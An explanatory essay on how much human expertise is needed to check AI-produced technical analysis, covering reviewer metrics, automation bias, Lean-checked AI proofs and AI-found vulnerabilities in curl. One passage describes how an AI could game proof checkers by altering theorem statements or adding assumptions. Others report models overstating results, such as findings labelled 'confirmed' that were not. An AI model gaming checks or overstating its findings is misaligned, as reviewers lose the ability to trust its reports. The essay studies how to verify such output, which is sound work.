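# How much human expertise is needed to check technical analysis produced by AI

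## What it means to check an AI system's analysis

AI systems now produce findings that once came only from trained specialists, such as a proof of a theorem, a report of a security flaw, a diagnosis or a forecast of a company's earnings. The term "AI-generated technical analysis" covers findings like these that people act on. Before anyone acts on a finding, a reviewer usually has to accept, correct or reject it. How much the reviewer needs to know matters in practice because expert hours are scarce and a reviewer who knows too little may mostly add delay.

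*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which family doctors saw a diagnosis suggested by an AI assistant and could enter, amend or ignore it. The suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and in 29 of those 51 (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched it. In a comparison group, the assistant ran in the background and doctors could not see its suggestions. There the suggestion was wrong in 47 of 120 consultations, and in 19 of those 47 (40%) the doctor made the same mistake anyway. The difference between the groups could still be chance (p = 0.09). A reviewer who passes a wrong finding may therefore have deferred to the AI, or may have made the same mistake independently. Telling doctors to be more sceptical might reduce deference, but it does not help a doctor who would have got the diagnosis wrong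 alone.

Checking an AI system's analysis draws on three abilities that are easily confused. The first is producing the analysis from scratch, such as reaching a diagnosis or writing a proof. The second is recognising an error in a finding one has been given. Many people who could never have found a proof can see that one of its lines does not follow from the line before. The third is picking out the finding that needs closer checking when all of them read well.

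AI models can often recognise an error when asked about it, yet fail to look for it unprompted. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) describes how four leading models responded to business scenarios in which two things went together but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models held back from a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials when the request had an academic framing, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice. Among the prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, only one answer in 200 stayed cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships", they became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases. But that request identifies the flaw, and the advice itself does not. A manager who has never heard of confounding (a hidden third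 factor that drives both things) would therefore have no reason to make the request.

### How anyone finds out what the right answer was

Scoring a reviewer or an AI system requires ground truth, which is the answer that counts as right and the procedure that established it. These procedures differ greatly in speed and in how they fail.

Checking a mathematical proof can be mechanical. A person or an AI system writes the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. This removes nearly all doubt about the steps. The theorem statement still needs checking, because it may not express the claim people had in mind, and the proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

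Many claims about software can be tested. If a report describes an input that crashes a server, an engineer can send the server that input and see whether it crashes. A crash is strong evidence of a fault, but not that an attacker could exploit it. If the server doesn't crash, that is weaker evidence that the report is wrong, because the engineer may have set up the test badly. Similar care is needed when an automated check (a program or a second AI system that tests a finding) reports nothing. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that code can compile even when the security scanners have failed to analyse it, so work continues as though the code had been checked.

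Some analyses can be checked against later results. A biopsy shows whether the shadow on a scan was cancer, and a company's reported earnings show whether the forecast was close. But these results can take time to arrive, and they aren't collected evenly across cases. Doctors mostly biopsy what already looks suspicious, so a cancer that both the AI system and the reviewer missed can go uncounted for years. A badly reasoned forecast can also come true, so one year's earnings are weak evidence of whether the reasoning was sound.

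Researchers who cannot wait for events to show whether an analysis was right use an answer key. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with hotel reviews, half of them fakes that paid online workers had written to order, so the way the reviews were collected established which were fake. Most answer keys do not have such a reliable source. They depend on someone writing down the answers, and where that person made a mistake, someone who checks an analysis correctly is marked wrong.

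The last resort is to treat agreement among experts as ground truth, although experts can agree and still be wrong. People who learned from the same textbook can share its errors, and adding an AI system to the panel does not necessarily add an independent judgment. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second model that agree on a wrong answer because both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

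The cases below start with proofs and software flaws, because a machine can check much of that work within minutes. They then move, roughly in order, to medical scans and clinical questions, and finally to research and business analysis, where the correct answer becomes known late or specialists dispute it.

### Scoring a reviewer

Given some ground truth, two proportions describe how a reviewer does. The detection rate is the share of wrong findings that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct findings that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Neither means much alone: as Gan and Gan observe, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

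d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula assumes that every finding gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for wrong findings than for right ones and varies around each average. The index d' is the distance between the two averages, assuming that both spreads are equal. A reviewer who cannot tell wrong findings from right ones has a d' of zero. The reviewer separately chooses how strong the impression must be to reject a finding, and changing that threshold changes both rates but not d'.

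Suppose an AI system delivers 1,000 findings, of which 50 are wrong. An expert catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A novice catches 40% and rejects 15%, which gives −0.25 + 1.04, or about 0.8. Suppose the AI system then improves until only 5 findings in 1,000 are wrong, while both reviewers stay as good as before.

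| Reviewer | Wrong findings in 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors passed | Right findings rejected | Right findings rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 40 | 10 | about 48 | 1.2 |
| Novice | 50 | 20 | 30 | about 143 | 7.1 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 | 1 | about 50 | 12.4 |
| Novice | 5 | 2 | 3 | about 149 | 74.6 |

With 50 errors, the expert's review is clearly useful. It reduces the share of wrong findings among those accepted from 5% to about 1%, and nearly half of the findings the expert rejects are wrong. The novice's review reduces the share only to 3.6% and rejects 143 correct findings. With 5 errors, the expert is just as skilled but rejects about twelve correct findings for every wrong one caught, because there are now 995 correct findings to reject by mistake and only 5 errors to catch.

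Whether this is worth paying for depends on what the mistakes cost. Review pays for itself when

Checking an AI system's analysis is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than the loss from rejecting correct findings plus the resources spent on review. The harm prevented is the number of errors caught multiplied by the harm of acting on a wrong finding. The loss is the number of correct findings rejected multiplied by the loss from each, and the resources spent are the number of findings reviewed multiplied by the resources each review takes.

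If we ignore the reviewer's time, the expert facing 50 errors breaks even when a wrong finding does 1.2 times the harm of losing a right one. With 5 errors, the threshold is 12.4 times. If we count the time spent reviewing a finding as a tenth of the harm of losing a right one, the thresholds rise to about 3.7 and 37. For the novice with 5 errors, the threshold is about 125. A missed cancer may well be bad enough, compared with an unnecessary second scan, to meet such a threshold, but a slightly wrong paragraph in a market summary probably isn't.

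The expert can lose fewer correct findings by demanding stronger grounds before rejecting anything. With d' unchanged at 2.5, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% lowers the detection rate to about 56%. The expert then loses between three and four correct findings per error caught, instead of twelve, but misses about two errors in five. Alternatively, the organisation can send rejected findings to a second reviewer instead of discarding them, so that a false alarm only adds one more review. The table's assumption that reviewers' detection rate holds steady when almost everything they see is right is optimistic, because people tend to grow careless with an aid that has not failed for a long time.

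Rare errors also make a reviewer's performance harder to measure. At 5 errors per 1,000 findings, scoring a reviewer on 100 naturally occurring errors would take 20,000 findings. In such cases, Gan and Gan recommend seeding errors, which means planting known mistakes in work that has otherwise passed verification and counting how many the reviewer finds. They calculate that 100 flawed cases and 100 clean ones are enough to estimate d' with a standard error of about 0.25, for a reviewer who catches half the errors with 5% false alarms. That is easily precise enough to distinguish the expert in the example from the novice, but not to distinguish two fairly good reviewers. Seeded errors also test only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and a new AI system may make other kinds.

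The quality of the answer key also matters more when the AI system makes few errors. A key that is wrong in one case in a hundred mislabels about ten findings in every thousand. This is a minor problem if the AI system made 50 errors in those thousand findings, but if it made only 5, the key contains more mistakes than the work it grades.

### Did the advice change anyone's mind?

The detection rate cannot separate the two kinds of doctor in the opening example, the one who deferred and the one who would have erred anyway. For that one needs to know what the person thought before seeing the AI system's answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer alone first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. They drop the cases in which the person and the AI system agreed from the start and compute two shares from the rest:

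- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In the hotel-review experiment, 199 people judged 16 reviews each, drawn from a set on which the AI advice was right exactly half the time. Those who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues read the high second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but it is not obvious that it shows this. People gave up their own answer at nearly the same rate whether the advice against it was wrong (28.1%) or right (29.6%), which looks more like general stubbornness than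 discernment. Their accuracy was 55.5% alone and 53.9% with the advice. A second group also saw which words had driven the AI system's verdict. That group did modestly better, switching in 38.9% of the cases where it should have and 30.6% of those where it should not have, and its accuracy went from 53.9% to 56.3%.

The two failures are usually called over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues count over-reliance only when the person first had the right answer and then gave it up. A doctor who accepts wrong advice but would have made the same mistake unaided has therefore over-relied under the first definition but not the second. The narrower definition can also mislead in studies of expertise, because a novice who is rarely right at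 first contributes few cases to relative self-reliance, the measure based on it, and can score well on those few while accepting most of the AI's errors.

### Following the machine, and refusing to

Before generative AI, researchers had already described automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what the aid fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that they first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors on matters such as diagnosis. The standard account, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, meaning slack monitoring of a machine. Earlier work had treated these as separate problems, but the paper explains both through attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete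 with the automated one for their attention. Gan and Gan summarize this research as showing that experts are susceptible too, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented the bias. If the bias comes from how people direct their attention, more knowledge can at best reduce it. In an experiment with mammograms, experience weakened the effect but did not remove it.

In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers, focusing on clinical decision support, and concluded that automation bias appears fairly consistently across fields. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes that conclusion alongside evidence from public administration that complicates it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies in which people received a numeric prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than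 the expert, and the civil servants in the last study followed the algorithm less. Some apparent deference to machines may be a general tendency to follow advice.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because a machine gave it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found both tendencies in the clinical literature. Ten of its 57 studies described over-reliance or a related bias, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or who lost trust sharply after seeing the system err even though it was performing about as well as expected. In a study of endoscopy for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer when the AI suggestion was also correct.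 *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* calls this algorithm aversion. That may be right, but the study lacks the comparison with human advice that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made, and the experts might have overruled a colleague just as readily. Confidence in their own judgment does not explain the result well either, because these experts had started out agreeing with the suggestion.

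### Whether the pair does better than its better half

Some people follow AI too much and others too little, so pairing a person with an AI system could improve or worsen performance. The hoped-for result is complementarity, in which the two together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference in performance divided by the spread of scores, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

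The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI system was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI system alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, so most of this evidence concerns something close to review. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the results differ because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. The pooled data do not test this explanation, but the researchers point to an experiment that kept the design and the AI system's accuracy the same across tasks. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI system again 73%, and the two together 69%.

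A reviewer weaker than the AI system may still be useful. An accuracy score usually counts every error the same, so it cannot show whether a reviewer who lowers average accuracy by a few points also stops the one finding in a thousand that would do real damage. Most of the experiments also had the person and the AI system each make the whole decision. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and those produced too few results to support a conclusion.

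The systems in that collection were mostly of an older, non-generative kind. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI system alone. As before, the AI system helped more where it outperformed the person. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in the earlier data, were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although this part of the analysis is exploratory.

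AutoAnalysis is also AI-generated technical analysis. AI agents searched the literature, decided which papers qualified and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked random samples. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose extracted figures it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues call their audit a sanity check and acknowledge that agreement between agents does not prove accuracy, since models from different families may make similar errors.

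## Mathematical proofs: what a proof checker leaves to the expert

When an AI system writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a specialist has to read it line by line to check it. In February 2026 OpenAI posted its model's attempts at First Proof, ten research-level problems set by experts in the relevant fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after specialists had commented, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten attempts were likely correct. One attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, and specialists were still assessing several others.

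By the autumn, AI companies were publishing many proofs with a version that a computer can check. Specialists don't have to read these proofs line by line, but some of the remaining work takes as much expertise as before.

### How Lean checks a proof

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. It is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. In Lean, a statement works like a data type and a proof like a value of that type, so checking a proof means confirming that the value has the right type. The writer can use any amount of automation to find a proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step of the finished proof the same way, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

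The kernel can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, mentions a recent "soundness bug", the kind of fault that could let the kernel accept a proof of something false. One protection is to run the same proof through a second, independently written checker.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that lets people cite standard facts instead of proving them again. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Even so, formal proofs used to be very slow to write. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written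 a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November, is longer still. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its length as 17.4 million lines. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

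Running the checker can take substantial work. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, which he managed only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's checklist for such claims, *Did you prove it?*, includes whether the code compiles and whether Lean is in fact checking the proof. Answering those questions takes a competent programmer with a big enough computer, but no knowledge of number theory.

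### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a formal statement can miss the intended claim. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers and says that two cubes never add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. Xena gives a Lean version of the theorem that looks right and is false. In a slightly altered form, one can even prove the opposite:

```lean
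def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

theorem claim_fails : ¬ FermatClaim :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The first two lines define a statement: for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ is never equal to zⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The last two lines use this to prove that the statement is false. The proof is valid and passes the machine check, but it doesn't disprove Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive integers.

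A reviewer has to know that ℕ in Lean starts at zero and that Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers to spot the slip. A mathematician who has learned some Lean sees it immediately. Research-level statements are harder because Mathlib often lacks the definitions they need, so someone has to write them first. Xena reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

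The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Around 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library determine what the theorem's statement means. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that don't belong to any of the regular families. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully.

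He argues that by far the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The argument is good for this theorem. The classification is a claim that a list of groups is complete, so a garbled definition would most likely leave a real group off the list and make the statement false, and then no proof of it would compile. The argument is much weaker where a mistake makes the theorem easier to prove. If a definition is so strict that nothing satisfies it, any claim about all the objects it describes is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a very short proof.

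An AI system under pressure to produce a proof might also exploit such gaps. Lean users know the common tricks, and in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* they discuss people who changed the theorem statement or added assumptions. The tool Comparator catches both by checking a submitted proof against a statement fixed in advance and allowing only listed axioms (assumptions that Lean accepts without proof).

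Comparator alone cannot settle challenges that leave a blank for the solver to fill in. Suppose the solver must fill the blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the answer is equivalent to an open conjecture. A solver could instead write the conjecture itself in the blank. The proof would pass, because the conjecture is equivalent to itself, but it would not show whether the conjecture is true. The tool's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, to check whatever fills the blank.

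### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to Xena, around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, a guide to part of the release).

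A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting some of the statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors.

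None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. All three were withdrawn because of one sign error, a kind of mistake that a proof checker catches. The episode is weak evidence for Lean, though, because a single mistake placed at random among the 722 manuscripts would have missed those with Lean code more than half the time. The reason to trust the formalised results more is how the kernel works. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts don't give an error rate either, since hardly anyone had read the rest. Leech and colleagues add that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

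According to Xena, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them, about one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete.

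Readers can notice the gap only by comparing the code with the paper, and a "Lean" label may discourage them from doing so. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that people had still not done all the necessary tests for many of the papers, although he had no reason to believe that any would fail.

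### What experts did after the checker had finished

Later in October OpenAI changed how it released such results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand them. One of the new results was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, an article for the Chinese outlet DoNews, reports that the model produced the proof on 18 October and that a formally checked version in Lean was ready the next day. OpenAI then spent most of the following week consulting experts about how mathematicians should work on the proof, and on their advice it released both versions directly on 26 October.

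The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, also checked in Lean. Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis, which holds that one basic problem in logic cannot be solved much faster than by brute force, and hundreds of papers rest on it. OpenAI invited three specialists to lead the work of verifying, studying and explaining the result. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, so they are especially well placed to judge whether a formal version of it expresses what they meant. The disproof removes a reason for thinking that many computing tasks are hard, but researchers still have to work out which tasks can be done faster, by how much, and with what algorithms.

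OpenAI reported no Lean check for a third result, on the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force that binds quarks). Experts, including at least one Nobel laureate in physics, were reviewing the argument itself, which is the older way to check a proof.

On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number computed from an n by n grid of entries. It states that no circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent if the circuit's size grows only as a fixed power of n. Such circuits do exist for the determinant, a close relative. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size of about exp((log n)^(4/3)), ignoring constants, and OpenAI's about exp((log n)^(5/4)). Both minimums eventually exceed every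 fixed power of n, because nᵏ equals exp(k · log n) and the exponents 4/3 and 5/4 are greater than 1. They are still far below 2ⁿ, roughly the size of the best circuits known.

Both proofs came with Lean code, which in Aaronson's view certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally require. When he wrote about them the next day, he was already trying to understand why they work. As far as he could tell, both compress the problem and then use diagonalisation, an old technique that builds something guaranteed to differ from every item on a list. That should explain how the proofs get past one known obstacle to such results, but he could not yet say how they get past a second. The answer doesn't affect whether VP ≠ VNP is true, but it may well affect whether the same ideas could help with the more famous question of P versus NP. The theorem had raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only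 from 95% to 96%.

Aaronson also predicted that people determined to deny AI's achievements would seize on any small deviation between the Lean code and the written proof. His impatience is understandable when only the wording differs. But the Lech manuscript shows that a deviation can also be the difference between a corollary and a 66-year-old conjecture, so someone has to check each deviation to know whether it matters. This should be fairly quick for VP ≠ VNP, because stating it requires little more than definitions of the permanent and of a circuit.

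### Whose idea it was, and whether it matters

Lean accepts proofs of known and new theorems alike, and its verdict doesn't show where the ideas came from. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard identified the human proof that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem follows. He had been formalising a modern version himself and could see that this was a different one, based on Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. Someone who did not know both versions could have confirmed that the code compiled but could not have credited the right people.

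Judging importance takes similar background. Leech and colleagues report that the October release included apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had drawn up that ranking. The release also contained a proof, with Lean code, of the Unique Games conjecture, which would imply that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had spent much of her career on the conjecture. With that background, she noticed in one evening that the release also proved the conjecture's main applications without using the conjecture. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, based on a construction she knew. Aaronson (2026), her husband, quotes her messages from that night in *The Mathocalypse*.

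Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable. It relied on earlier work without explaining why this was possible despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out what one component of the proof was for, she had to ask another AI model, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. These problems don't cast doubt on the theorem, but they make the proof hard to learn from, even for a leading expert.

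Experts can repair that if they treat the paper as their own. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Their result settled a question that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model and, in a passage Aaronson quotes, described their own part as carefully verifying the argument, then simplifying and clarifying it. They had chosen the problem and put their names to the result, so they had good reason to do the work well.

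### Who does the reading

The day after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) protested that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". One practical objection is the labour of checking the manuscripts. Journals rely mostly on unpaid referees, and a company that can generate papers by the hundred leaves the reading to them. About 400 of the manuscripts had no Lean code. If a referee could check each of these in a working week, which would be quick for a research paper, one person would need more than eight years to check all of those manuscripts.

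Where the Lean code states the main theorem, formalisation removes much of this work. The referee can skip the search for errors in the proof and spend the time on the statement, the definitions behind it and the questions of credit and interest. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result, and presents Lean as a way to avoid repeated manual checking.

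The reply does not help the referee with the manuscripts that lack code, but it weakens the company's excuse. If a model can formalise the proof of local smoothing in a day, its owner can often do the same for other proofs before publishing them. Individual mathematicians can do it too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. The complaint is therefore stronger against releasing proofs unformalised than against AI-written proofs as such. Some results will still be hard to formalise, particularly where the library lacks the basic definitions.

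Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but oppose calls to do it as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Axiom's library suggests one way this could happen. If later theorems build on AI-written definitions that no expert has checked, a mistake in one definition changes what all those theorems mean, and every proof will still compile. Checking a definition once serves every later theorem that uses it, so an hour of an expert's time may be worth more on a shared definition than on any single proof.

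## Reports of software flaws: findings that can be tested by running them

Someone who reports a vulnerability claims that a program has a fault and that an attacker could use it to do harm. Checking the first claim is largely a mechanical matter of running a reproducer, a small script or input from the reporter that should make the program crash or a test fail. The second claim depends on how people use the software, which a reviewer cannot learn from the reproducer.

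### From a working reproducer to a vulnerability

One of the fullest public records of this work comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *Scrutinize our assessments* and other posts how the project's small security team handles reports. The team first checks whether the behaviour is a fault at all, because people often report something odd that the documentation already warns about. It then considers whether the problem could plausibly hurt a real user, and grades it low, medium, high or critical, often based on how it graded similar cases. A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in a public register that security teams around the world act on.

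Running code helps with some of the later steps too. Someone can try the reproducer on older versions to find when the fault first appeared, and keep it as a permanent test that the repair works. But running code cannot settle how serious a fault is. In December 2025 the curl team fixed a bug in how curl matched a website's name against its security certificate. Everyone agreed that the bug was real, but it mattered only for a kind of name that the internet's naming system does not allow, so the team refused to call it a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes, which took from February to late June 2026 to side with curl.

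A more serious case went much faster. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a flaw found with the company's AI scanner and supplied a complete reproducer. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Assessing its severity still required people who knew the code. They judged that an attempted attack would most likely just crash the program, and rated the severity high rather than critical.

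Writing a reproducer used to be one of the harder parts of a reporter's work. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, says that with AI it now takes "just a prompt or two". More reports therefore reach the team with a working demonstration, and the remaining decisions are mostly matters of judgement.

### What happened to curl's maintainers

Before 2025, a little over 15% of the reports sent to curl described real vulnerabilities. By July 2025 the share had fallen to about 5%, as Stenberg reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). About a fifth of the reports were "AI slop", text that a model had generated and nobody had properly checked. The project began asking reporters whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. At the end of January 2026 curl closed its bounty programme,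 which had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

The bad reports soon stopped, and curl received many more good ones. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all of them involved AI, and that the share confirmed was back to 15–16%. He had suspected that the prize money attracted the bad reports, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no comparable flood. In an informal poll, people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, git, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend as curl. Ending curl's bounty doesn't explain the better reports at those projects, so better models are the likelier cause.

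The table also includes counts from single weeks and from scans of the whole codebase. They come from Stenberg's letters of 20 December 2025 (*Daniel's week*), 11 April 2026 and 12 June 2026, his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), and the post on OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects.

| When | What arrived | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 reports a week | about 5% |
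| One week in December 2025 | 12 reports through the platform HackerOne | 0 |
| March to April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 reports | 1 |
| May 2026 | 5 findings from Anthropic's Mythos model | 1 |
| June 2026 | 22 issues from a security engineer apparently using OpenAI's models | 1 |
| November 2026 | 45 findings from OSS-Scanner | 5 |

A low confirmation rate means something different in 2026 than it did in 2025. Of the 45 findings in November, 36 were bugs that the team wanted to fix but did not consider vulnerabilities. Three were not bugs. Another mistook the correct behaviour for the flaw, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. To reject that patch, a reviewer had to know which of two behaviours was correct, because running the code would only have shown which one curl currently had.

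Checking the Mythos findings also required knowledge of curl itself. The model had labelled all five "confirmed", and the team spent several hours narrowing the list to one. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already covers, so a capable security engineer who had never read it might well have accepted them.

### How often experts agreed with the model

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave selected organisations early access to find and fix flaws. The published evidence on its accuracy was limited at first. Contractors had checked 198 of its reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity grade in 89% of them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that outsiders did not know how often the model had flagged sound code as flawed, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that the claim that Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws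 was an extrapolation from those 198 reports.

In May Anthropic released results from a larger sample. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The Decoder reported that only 62.4% of the findings were both real and high or critical, so the model had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws. This is worse than the 89% in the first sample, even though the test was more lenient in one way, counting a "critical" rating as correct if the flaw was only "high". The second sample contained only findings that the model had rated as serious, where there is the most room to exaggerate.

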